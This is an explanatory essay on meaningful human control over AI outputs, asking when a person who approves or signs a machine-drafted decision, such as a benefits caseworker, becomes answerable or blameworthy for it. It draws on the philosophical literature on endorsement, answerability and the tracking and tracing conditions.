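# Meaningful human control over machine outputs: when choosing or approving an output makes a person responsible for it

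## What people do with machine outputs, and what being responsible for them means

Meaningful human control is control that keeps people responsible for what a system does, even when they do not operate it directly. It matters whenever a person chooses, approves or signs a *machine output*, which is a text, image, recommendation, decision or proposed action produced by an AI system. This is now an ordinary part of work. In *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Michael Klenk points out that people rely on these systems to draft messages, organise tasks and give substantive advice. When an outcome depends on such help, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility among the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the user.

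In March 2026, for instance, Nevada's employment agency was planning to use a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee would still hold the hearing, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool would then review the evidence and relevant law and write a ruling, which the referee would have to sign off on before it went out. Whether signing off makes the referee responsible for the ruling depends on what the referee actually does and on what "responsible" means.

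### Selecting, approving, signing, authorising

*Selection* means picking one output from several that the machine offers. For example, someone might ask for a letter of condolence, get four versions and send one. That person has compared and ranked the versions but did not decide which four to choose from. Unless they can also reject all four or ask again, they control only which of the four is sent.

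*Approval* means letting a single proposed output take effect. The person has no alternatives to compare and can only accept or reject the output, so the value of their veto depends on the information they have. A Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), gives a military example. A soldier far from the fighting gives a drone all the information he has about a terror suspect. The drone searches on its own and signals when it has finished. The soldier looks at the result and orders the drone to fire, but because of a manufacturing defect it has found the wrong man. According to the chapter, the soldier is still responsible for the death, though most people would probably say he is less responsible than if he had used a pistol, because the information he acted on came from the drone.

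Signing a drafted text is a form of *endorsement*, which means adopting an output as one's own by signing it, publishing it or acting on it as one's own judgement. The signer can usually change any word, so signing gives more control over the output than a bare veto does, but it also commits the signer to more. A doctor who signs a machine-written referral vouches for it, and the hospital that receives it will read it that way, whereas a guard who waves through a van that a scanner has cleared does not vouch for what is inside.

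A person can also authorise a whole class of outputs in advance, such as refunds below fifty dollars or routine replies to customers. The system then acts within those limits, and the person sees an individual output only after it has taken effect, if at all. The person can therefore exercise control only by setting good limits beforehand and monitoring the system afterwards, with some means of stopping it.

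Staff shortages push organisations towards authorising machine outputs in advance. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, as saying that his agency no longer has the resources for a person in the loop and wants tools that do the work "and then report back to us". His conditions included minimal privileges for the AI agents and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop and compared the situation to handing a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences".

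Engineers have graded arrangements like these for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sets out a newer scale for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and the approver may specify in advance when it must ask. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" at the approver level. A more exact term for these is *nominal approval*, which means approval that a person gives without the knowledge, time, power or attention to refuse for good reason.

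Such a scale describes one user and one agent. In an organisation, several of these acts can apply to the same output. In August 2024, Nevada officials approved a contract that required the tool to produce rulings that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. That comes close to authorising a class of drafts with a known share of bad ones. The referee then signs each ruling separately. If a ruling is wrong, at least two people helped bring it about, one by approving the contract and another by signing the ruling.

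### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in an essay on Hippo Reads, to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning it was his duty. He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he was at fault. He claimed that the storms were responsible, meaning only that they caused the loss.

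A person can cause harm and be entirely blameless. In an example from the Cambridge chapter, a careful scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxin when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused their deaths, but nobody would judge her as they would a scientist who dropped the tube on purpose.

*Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify something to the people it affected. Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) uses the example of a damaged car to distinguish it from blame. You come home to find your car smashed, and a man tells you that he drove into it. You would not blame him straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. If he explains that he swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road, he has answered for the damage and deserves no blame,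 whereas if he swerved to avoid a snail, he has still answered for it but is to blame. Duff adds that in ordinary morality people must answer even for pure accidents, so someone who knocks over a vase owes its owner an explanation even if a rushing child pushed them. On Duff's view, being answerable creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough explanation defeats.

*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame because one was at fault, and *liability* means being open to legal penalty or having to pay compensation, with or without fault. A person can be blameworthy without being liable, or liable without being blameworthy. English law once made it an offence to possess certain drugs even for someone who reasonably took them for baking powder, so a blameless person could be liable. A guest who carelessly breaks a vase is to blame for it but has not committed criminal damage, which requires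 intention or recklessness. A 1971 statute still required the prosecution to prove only possession of the drugs, but allowed the accused to escape conviction by proving that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what he was carrying. Duff calls this strict answerability, as opposed to strict liability. The law requires people to explain themselves before anyone has shown them to be at fault, and acquits them if the explanation is good.

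Credit is not simply the reverse of blame. The Hippo Reads essay gives the example of a bank robber, Bonnie, who pulls a drowning child from a fountain because she wants a human shield. It would be odd to praise her for saving the child's life. Praise may also require more than blame does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry notes that a minor wrong can reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour seems too little to earn praise. Someone who forwards a machine's letter unread may therefore deserve no credit if it is excellent, yet be to blame if it is bad.

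### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person who causes a harm deserves blame for it only if she meets two conditions. The *control condition* requires that she was able to influence what happened, and the *knowledge condition* requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the pair back at least to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers regard knowledge as one component of control, so that there is a single condition with two parts.

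Duff's vase example illustrates each condition. A guest who breaks a vase because a running child knocked them into it is not to blame, because they had no control. A guest who breaks a vase by opening a door is also not to blame if someone had just put the vase behind it. They controlled the door but had no reason to expect the vase to be there.

Duff reports two reasons for requiring such conditions. The first is that punishment is a burden the state imposes by force, and people control their own lives only if they have the ability and a fair opportunity to avoid it. The second is that a conviction condemns someone as a wrongdoer, which is unjust if they were not at fault. Both reasons concern criminal law, but they largely apply to everyday blame too, because it is also unpleasant and also accuses a person of doing wrong.

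A person who didn't know what an action would do may still be to blame if they should have known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. It excuses him much less if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet, or never read the warning sign above the button. He is then to blame for his earlier failure to find out what the button did. Some philosophers hold that he is to blame only if he realised he was doing something wrong when he threw the booklet away, a condition that would excuse many careless people.

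The same entry describes another dispute, over whether John must have foreseen that Mary might break her arm or need only have believed that somebody might get hurt. This matters for anyone who checks outputs in bulk. On the stricter reading, a reviewer who knows that some of the drafts are bad, but not that this one is, has not met the knowledge condition for this one. On the looser reading, knowing that some are bad is enough.

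### The caseworker and her 120 decisions

A benefits caseworker receives 120 machine-drafted decisions in a six-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each. Five per cent of the drafts are wrong. She can edit or refuse any of them, and each goes out under her name. One day she approves a draft that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits.

The caseworker is invented, but her error rate is not unreasonably high. Nevada's contract allowed one wrong ruling in ten. In food aid, where several US states now use AI to flag problem cases, the national payment error rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. That figure includes overpayments as well as underpayments, so it is only a rough guide to the rate of wrong refusals.

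It is harder to judge whether three minutes per file is enough. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, the Nevada agency's chief information officer, estimated that a referee would take three to five minutes to check each ruling. Ten months later, before the rollout, an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that review could add between 10 and 30 minutes. At that pace, the caseworker would need between 20 and 60 hours for her 120 files. Stanfield's lower estimate also depended on the referees having sat through the hearing and knowing what to look for. The caseworker has no time for hearings in her six hours. The errors found in Nevada's testing included citing the wrong state law and missing some of the appeal documents. The agency says it has since fixed them, but a reviewer can catch that kind of omission only by going back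 to the file.

Each morning she can be nearly certain that some of the drafts she is about to receive are wrong, but she has no idea which. Five per cent of 120 is six wrong drafts on an average day, and if the errors are independent, a day with none comes up only about once in 470. She has full power over any single draft and could spend an hour on the family's file, but because someone else set her quota, she would have to take that hour from twenty others.

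Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to settle. Her signature was one cause of the family's loss, along with the tool and the agency's decision to use it. The family will want an explanation, and her name is on the letter. It is much less clear whether she deserves blame or only owes them an answer, and her liability will depend on local law. It is also not obvious that she earns any credit for the 114 decisions that were right.

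### Five views of her position

One view is that she became answerable to the family by adopting the decision as her own, whoever or whatever drafted it. A second is that responsibility depends on whether the whole arrangement responds to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and can be traced back to someone who understands both the system and their own part in it (tracing). A third is that approval can leave a *responsibility gap*, a harm caused through a machine that no one can fairly be held responsible for, because neither she nor anyone else had enough control or knowledge. Those who hold a fourth view reply that people who knowingly use a fallible machine are responsible for what it does, or that a gap, where one exists, is not the real problem. A fifth view is that human approval mostly shifts blame from those who built, bought and scheduled the system to the person who gave final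 approval.

People who hold these views disagree partly about evidence, including whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes at all. Another question is when picking one of the machine's options counts as a real choice. People also disagree about whether the credit for a good output and the blame for a bad one belong to the same person. Where professional and legal rules hold the signer responsible, there is the question of whether a signature alone should be enough. Courts and regulators have to work out how to tell a person who really decided from one who approved only nominally.

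## The view that adopting an output makes a person answerable for it

The caseworker did not write the letter that cut off the family's benefits, and with three minutes per file she may barely have read it. On one view, she must still answer to the family for the decision, because she adopted it as her own when she signed the letter. Defenders of this view must explain how endorsing something can make it one's own when someone or something else produced it, and why owning it should bring a duty to answer for it.

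### How endorsement could make something one's own

Philosophers first worked out this idea for desires. Harry Frankfurt noticed that people do not choose most of their desires, yet some seem to belong to them more fully than others. His best-known example compares two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and will take it, but one hates and fights the craving, while the other is glad of it. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict had made the craving his own and could be responsible for taking the drug, even though he could not have stopped himself.

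*toward post cartesian theology part 4* (2007) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt applied the same thought to a person's whole character. He held that a man takes responsibility for his character, and so becomes responsible for it, when he identifies with some of his attitudes, "whether or not it was he that caused himself to have them". A machine's draft seems to fit this pattern, since the caseworker did not produce the letter and, on Frankfurt's view, its origin is not what counts. The parallel is limited, though, because Frankfurt was writing about how attitudes become part of a person, and a letter does not become part of anybody. The caseworker can instead identify with the judgement that the letter is correct and with the act of sending it.

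Philosophers dispute whether identification is enough for responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) reads Frankfurt as saying that it is enough, at least for responsibility that does not derive from an earlier action, and argues against him. Greenspan thinks many people have misread Frankfurt. On her reading, he ties responsibility to free action, meaning doing what one wants, and ties the endorsement of one's desires to free will. If so, the caseworker could be responsible for sending the letter just because she meant to send it, without any act of adopting it.

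Frankfurt also had to explain what it means to identify with a desire. If it means having a second desire in favour of the first, one can ask whether the person identifies with the second, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Satisfaction requires less of a reviewer than commitment does. On her ninetieth file, she may feel no resistance to approving a draft because she is hardly thinking about it. Under the later definition alone, such nominal approval would count as endorsement.

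Killmister points out in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy use the word "endorsement" for several things. It can mean wanting to have the desire one acts on, taking that desire to be a reason, or merely not feeling alienated from it. The caseworker might think one draft is right, think another is harsh but follows from the rules, and feel nothing about a third, yet sign all three in the same way. Even a sincere judgement may not be fully a person's own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the example of a woman who, on reflection, embraces the subordinate role her society taught her to accept.

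Christine Korsgaard's account of endorsement comes closer to explaining why a person should answer for what she adopts. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) starts from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. The impulse gives them a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection. They decide by consulting what she calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being somebody's mother or a member of a profession, and this identity rules out some actions.

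Korsgaard was explaining where moral obligation comes from, but her account also applies to signing paperwork. Someone who endorses a decision holds that there is a reason for it, and other people can then ask what the reason is. When the caseworker signs as a caseworker, she implies that a conscientious caseworker would cut off this family on these facts. If she never looked at the facts, she cannot defend that claim, which gives the family more cause to demand an answer from her.

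### Accepting blame in advance

Nobody can see what a signer was thinking, so it would be convenient if a public act of acceptance were enough to make her answerable. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) proposed such an act for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They were replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime if the robot that committed it had chosen its own ends, and that armies should therefore not use such robots. They answered that a president or general could write a "blank check" by publicly accepting, as a condition of holding office, blame and punishment for whatever the robots went on to do, even if this agreement were her only connection to it.

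They compare the connection to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people have agreed on it. They admit that scapegoating works in much the same way, by blaming someone who has no causal link to the harm. But unlike a scapegoat, the commander knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse. If she agrees, she gets the prestige of the office in exchange.

Champagne and Tonkens support the proposal with two analogies. The first is informed consent, which transfers some responsibility to the person who gives it. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, explains that a patient who agrees to a procedure gives up the right to complain if certain risks materialise, provided that the doctors did their work properly. The second is taking on a role. A ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do, even when no clear causal chain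 leads back to her, because that is part of the job. They also mention parents, who accept part of the responsibility for their children's behaviour, and the Nuremberg trials, which treated commanders as partly responsible for their troops.

Neither analogy fully supports the proposal. The patient gives up a complaint about harm to himself, but the commander's robots harm other people, who have not consented. The captain can train and discipline her officers, so she normally has some control over how they behave.

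The commander's acceptance must be informed and unforced. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is. Lower-ranking soldiers could also put on record that they are unwilling to use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens expect the requirement to make commanders careful, because anyone who doubts the robots would have a strong reason not to deploy them. They say the robots should stay in storage if nobody is willing to sign.

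The proposal was meant only for robots that choose their own ends and cannot suffer. Champagne and Tonkens thought people were responsible in ordinary ways for the remote-controlled and semi-autonomous weapons of the time. A tool that drafts benefit letters, none of which takes effect until someone signs it, is much more like those weapons. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extended the blank check beyond the military and had the person who switches a robot on accept responsibility for it, but they kept the restriction to fully autonomous machines. They now call what this person accepts "answerability", although it still opens her to blame and punishment if the robot does harm, and so goes well beyond a duty to explain.

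### Kiener's two dilemmas

Kiener agrees that people can make themselves responsible by an act of will, but denies that they can make themselves blameworthy that way. Suppose the commander tested the weapons thoroughly, had good reason to deploy them and could not have foreseen that they would fire on civilians. She would then be like the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is a negative moral judgement, a kind of anger or resentment, or a change in one's relationship with the person. Kiener argues that on any of these accounts, blame fits only someone who did wrong without justification or excuse, because otherwise nothing would distinguish it from sadness or disappointment.

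The commander therefore cannot make blame fitting by announcing in advance that she accepts it, just as a man cannot make it fitting to hate him by declaring that he deserves it. If she was careless, she is already to blame and her announcement adds nothing. Kiener, following Duff, says the same of criminal punishment.

A defender of the blank check could appeal to strict liability, since the law sometimes holds people liable without fault. Kiener answers that strict liability offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, and that they normally place the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. Killing innocent people carries great stigma, and the commander is not the main beneficiary of her country's weapons. These objections rest on the complaint that strict liability falls on people who had no meaningful control over whether they incurred it.

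Voluntary acceptance does not fully remedy that under the blank check, because the commander chooses to be liable only once, when she takes the post, and cannot yet foresee what she will be liable for. She would have real control if she could accept or refuse liability in each case, but she might then refuse, leaving nobody responsible for the harm. Kiener's second dilemma is that giving the commander more discretion makes the arrangement fairer but less able to close the responsibility gap.

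Champagne and Tonkens replied that the robot would not have acted if the person had not vouched for it, and that she knew an autonomous robot might do harm. She is therefore indirectly at fault, and they think that is enough to blame her when no more direct fault can be found. This reply does not seem to escape the first dilemma. If switching the robot on was reckless, she is to blame for that whether or not she vouched for it, and if it was reasonable, she did nothing wrong.

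Defenders of this view have a better answer to the second dilemma. If a robot cannot start until someone vouches for it, a refusal means there is no harm for anyone to answer for. Signatures on individual documents work the same way. The caseworker decides file by file, and a letter she refuses to sign does not go out, so her freedom to refuse does not lead to a harmful letter that nobody is responsible for. The quota is what takes away her discretion.

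### Making oneself answerable

Kiener's own proposal keeps the act of acceptance, but the person accepts a duty to explain to the people harmed by the output what happened. Further duties may follow, such as apologising, checking how the victims are doing and trying to prevent a repeat. Accepting these duties does not imply that the person was at fault, or even that she judged badly. Kiener's notion of answerability is close to Duff's.

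Kiener calls the ability to take on this duty a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people may or must do simply by communicating the intention to change it. Consent is one example, since a surgeon may operate once the patient has agreed. Promising is another, and Kiener bases his main argument on it.

The philosopher David Owens holds that people have the power to promise because it serves their interest in having authority over what others must do. If a friend promises to help you move house, you can hold him to it or let him off, and having that choice is valuable in itself. Your friend also has an interest in being able to give you this authority. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, and that one somebody just happens to offer is not enough. When a person owes them an explanation, the harm becomes a matter between people rather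 than just a misfortune to report to an insurer. The victims can also insist on the explanation or waive it, which gives them an active part in what happens next.

This fits how people ordinarily react to harm. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, an article on why people demand answers, describes someone hurt by a friend's carelessness. She can express her disappointment to get recognition, an apology and better behaviour in future from the friend.

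The person who takes responsibility also benefits. She can comfort the victims, build or maintain a relationship with them, and act generously at some personal sacrifice. Kiener's argument needs these benefits because a power must also make sense for the person who uses it. He doubts that accepting punishment without fault could serve her interests, but accepting a duty to explain might.

For readers who doubt that interests can create a power at all, Kiener offers an argument from contractualism, the theory that the correct moral principles are those that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. The philosopher Gary Watson has argued that a principle giving people the power to promise passes this test. Kiener thinks that a principle letting people make themselves answerable passes it too. Someone might reasonably reject such a principle if it exposed faultless people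 to blame or let anyone at all claim responsibility for a distant disaster, but Kiener's version doesn't allow either.

On Kiener's view, only people involved in making or using the system can make themselves answerable for what it does. A stranger is in no special position to explain an accident, and the victims might take a stranger's offer to answer for it as an insult, or as an attempt to protect the people who should be answering. Among those who were involved, Kiener considers how close each person was to the outcome and how important her contribution was. A user is usually closer, while a developer may have contributed more. The closer a person was, or the more important her contribution, the more likely it is that her taking responsibility will give the victims what they need.

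Kiener rejects the objection that the declaration does nothing because the victims' needs already oblige someone to respond. He argues that wanting someone to owe you something does not make them owe it, just as you are not obliged to paint your neighbour's house however much he would like you to be. Serious need may oblige people to help, but not to apologise, since a genuine apology admits responsibility. Where a duty already exists, a declaration can make it more definite, as a promise can. It also gives the victims a particular person to turn to when many people contributed to the harm.

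On Kiener's account, people can make themselves answerable after the harm as well as before it. Champagne and Tonkens call those who do so afterwards "martyrs" and think a just community should turn them away, as it would a Hollywood celebrity who asked to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. This is a good objection to punishing people for things they had nothing to do with, but it has much less force against someone who was involved and offers only to explain. Champagne and Tonkens also point out that volunteers may not come forward, and Kiener largely concedes this. He thinks stepping forward can be morally required when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully, but people do not always do what morality requires. He accepts that his proposal may only slightly narrow the gap in answerability and may not narrow any gap in liability.

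Conradie and Nagel's *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025) also addresses the possibility that someone might take responsibility for an outcome when other people could not fairly hold them responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens quote an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a teenager commits a crime that his parent did nothing to cause. Nobody could fairly blame the parent, yet there would be something wrong with a parent who merely pointed out, correctly, that the crime was not hers. Champagne and Tonkens respond that the example works because everyone already knows whose son he is, whereas an autonomous robot has no parent.

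People can also take responsibility for the future by taking on a duty to see that things go well. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand argue that this can be reasonable even for something initially beyond a person's control. They note that people often judge taking on such a duty to be praiseworthy but not required. If answering for a machine's mistake were also not required, the victims would have little to rely on.

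### What the caseworker's signature does

The caseworker's name is on the family's letter, so nobody has to search for a person to answer for it. On Kiener's account, she is well placed to make herself answerable because she used the system, was the last person to handle the decision, and could have stopped it. It is less clear that she does so by signing, because the power to make oneself answerable works by communicating an intention, and she may mean her signature only as a record that she processed the file. Kiener allows that an apology might be enough in informal settings, without an explicit declaration. A family that receives a signed letter can reasonably assume that the official who signed it vouches for it, and the rules of some professions give a signature that meaning.

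Suppose the family asks her why they lost their benefits. She can tell them that she read the draft and found it consistent but didn't open the documents behind it. She may not know why the tool reached its conclusion. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a paper on AI-generated interpretations, takes answerability to include being able to give reasons for a judgement and respond to objections. It describes how a conclusion can gain lasting credit from an institution's backing when readers cannot tell how responsibility for it is divided, cannot demand reasons from whoever bears it, and cannot get the conclusion changed by producing new material. The caseworker's signature helps with the first problem by giving the family a name. To help with the others, she would have to be able to see what the draft relied on and reopen the decision.

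The paper also allows several people to share responsibility, as long as others can still tell how they share it. Even though the caseworker must answer for the letter, her managers must still answer for the quota.

Whether an official is to blame for a machine-drafted letter depends on how well she reviewed it in the time she had, not on whether she signed it. If she had time to read the draft but approved it without reading it, she was at fault, and she would have been equally at fault if the agency sent its letters out unsigned. If she had only three minutes and did everything anyone could do in that time, signing the letter does not make her blameworthy.

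The caseworker's employer requires her to sign, so she may not have accepted anything voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens use the word "voluntold" for people whom others volunteer without asking them. They distinguish this from a job with well-defined duties, where accepting the job means accepting the duties. If the caseworker joined the agency knowing that she would sign 120 machine-drafted decisions a day, she accepted this in some sense, though perhaps only because she needed the wage. If the agency introduced the tool and the quota after she joined, it cannot simply cite her original contract.

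Kiener replies that an employer can fairly make answerability, but not blame, a condition of a role. Punishing someone who is not at fault treats her merely as an object of blame, while asking her to explain herself treats her as capable of moral conversation. He calls this strict answerability and developed the idea further in later work. Making answerability part of the job would also reduce the dependence on volunteers.

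But if the duty comes with the job, the individual act of endorsement does not create it. The caseworker owes the family an explanation because answering for such letters is part of her work, and her signature mainly identifies which caseworker to ask. Kiener's reply preserves the conclusion that she is answerable but undermines much of the claim that adopting the output makes her so.

Kiener points out in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* that a poor answer can leave the caseworker to blame, so the duty to answer may also be heavier than it sounds. A caseworker who must answer for 120 letters a day and cannot find out how the tool arrived at them will often have a poor answer. Her best excuse is that the agency gave her three minutes per letter, but the people who set that limit did not sign the letter. An agency that makes its caseworkers answerable should therefore give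 them enough time and information to answer well, and the authority to correct a decision when their answer is not good enough.

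## The view that control must run through human reasons

On a second view, control depends less on the caseworker's signature than on whether the whole arrangement around her responds to human reasons and can be traced back to someone who understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave this view its best-known form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), thinking mainly of weapons.

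### A phrase from the weapons debate

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human help. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces it to a 2013 publication by the campaign group Article 36. The group wanted people, rather than computers, to keep control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Diplomats and scholars soon took up the phrase, partly because "control" sounded more exact than having a person "in the loop". By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

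There was less agreement about what such control required. Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons, held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought it enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Others wanted to use the term for different purposes, such as protecting human dignity or securing compliance with international law. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls the legal concept vague and contested, and cites Robbins and Davidovic, who have written on the term's many meanings and on its purpose. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control and mean quite different things by it.

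Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control precisely enough for engineers and lawmakers to use. They point out that a person can be present and still lack control. An operator may press a button by reflex when a light comes on, with no information or options that would let her do anything else. Or she may act deliberately and make a real difference to what happens, yet have no idea what the machine can and cannot do. A law cannot fix this by naming her as the responsible person, since a court might find it both unfair and difficult to convict her.

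### Guidance control

Their definition builds on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 described the control a person needs over an ordinary action to be morally responsible for it. They called it guidance control, and it requires that the process by which the person decides respond to reasons and be her own.

A process responds to reasons if, across a good range of situations, it would lead the person to notice a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go out, but be unable to. His phobia makes the process unresponsive, which excuses him. Frankfurt's willing addict is glad of his craving, but he would seem to fail the same test because he would take the drug whatever reasons he had to stop.

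The process becomes the person's own when she sees, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She chose a random method, so she can't blame the coin for the result. Someone who relies on a machine she knows to be fallible is in a similar position, although most people understand coins much better than they understand such a machine.

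Fischer and Ravizza wrote about mental processes within one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to everything through which people act, including machines. For the family's letter, the decision process includes the tool, the case file and the caseworker. Kozlovski notes that the theory also counts social and legal arrangements as part of the system, which here would include the caseworker's quota and the appeals procedure.

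### Tracking

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "respond" by borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the facts, meaning that she would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false.

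Suppose a man sees Federer win match point on television, switches off and concludes that Federer has won this year's Wimbledon. Because of rain, the channel was showing last year's final, but Federer goes on to win this year's too. The man's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so he does not know that Federer won.

The same test applies to the benefits office. If a family is entitled to benefits, the process should keep paying them, and if the family were not entitled, it should stop. A run of correct decisions does not prove that the process meets this test, because the test concerns what would happen in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled any husky in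 the snow a wolf. Similarly, in a town where 95 per cent of claimants were entitled, a benefits tool that approved every claim would be right 95 per cent of the time without responding to anything about the claimants.

Tracking requires a system to register the relevant facts and to change what it does when people's reasons change. If the legislature decided that families with a sick child should keep their benefits during a review, the drafts should change accordingly. No system does this perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for each use.

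They also leave open whose reasons the system should track, except that they must be human. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger would rather speed, so the reasons that matter most there may be those of lawmakers who never use the car. Tracking therefore doesn't require an operator. People can also improve tracking without changing the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane if the cars cannot yet deal safely with cyclists. A benefits agency could similarly keep certain kinds of file away from the tool.

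### Tracing

The second condition, *tracing*, concerns people's understanding. Philosophers often say that a drunk driver who can no longer control his car is still responsible for the crash, because his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to cases with several people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

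Van den Hoven had earlier used the example of airliners with automatic collision avoidance. Pilots can override the system but normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. Before the flight, a pilot should find out whether his equipment will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system then locks him into a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missing check. If he did what he could and an engineer was at fault, responsibility traces back to the engineer. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

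The person who satisfies tracing may be a designer or a commander who is far from the machine when it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree with Roorda that a weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each attack. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring generals to assess a weapon does not give them the ability to do it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once.

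Tracing is also meant to prevent harm. Someone who understands the system and knows they will have to answer for it has the means and the motive to step in early.

### Why approval satisfies neither condition by itself

A benefits office could have a very good tool that reads every document, applies the rules as the legislature intended and reaches a different conclusion when the facts are different. Its one weakness is that it occasionally counts a student grant as wages. The engineers know this, but they assume that caseworkers will catch the error and do not see the letters to families as their concern. The caseworkers know that families will hold them responsible, but they believe the tool has no such weakness. When a student wrongly loses her benefits, tracking holds at any reasonable threshold, but tracing fails because no single person had both the understanding and the sense of responsibility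 it requires. The example adapts one by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about programmers and military commanders, in which they say there is arguably a responsibility gap.

In a hypothetical office, the manager who chose the tool wants correct decisions and knows that people will blame her for bad ones. She has the test reports and the training to understand them, but hasn't read them. The reports show that the tool reacts mostly to how legible the scanned documents are, much as the classifier reacted to snow. The tracing condition is met, because the manager was in a position to understand the tool and a wrong refusal therefore traces back to her. The tracking condition is not met, because the decisions don't respond to her reasons or the legislature's.

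In both offices a caseworker clicks "approve" on every letter. In the first, she does not learn about the student grants by clicking. In the second, her approval helps only if she would have refused a draft spoiled by a bad scan. More generally, an approval improves tracking only to the extent that the reviewer would have withheld it from a bad draft. If the caseworker passes every draft, six wrong letters go out on an average day, the same number as without her review, and if she catches half of the errors, three go out.

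Her own office is harder to assess. The five per cent error rate measures how often the tool is wrong but not what it responds to. If most of the errors fall on people who sent in a document late, for example, the tool may be responding to the date rather than to whether they are entitled. On tracing, the caseworker knows that the family will hold her responsible and how many drafts are wrong, but not what tends to go wrong with them. If a manager does know, and accepts that the letters are partly his doing, he meets the tracing condition. On this view, someone who never saw the family's letter may be responsible for their loss, whereas on the endorsement view the first candidate is the person who signed it.

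### Whose reasons, and which ones

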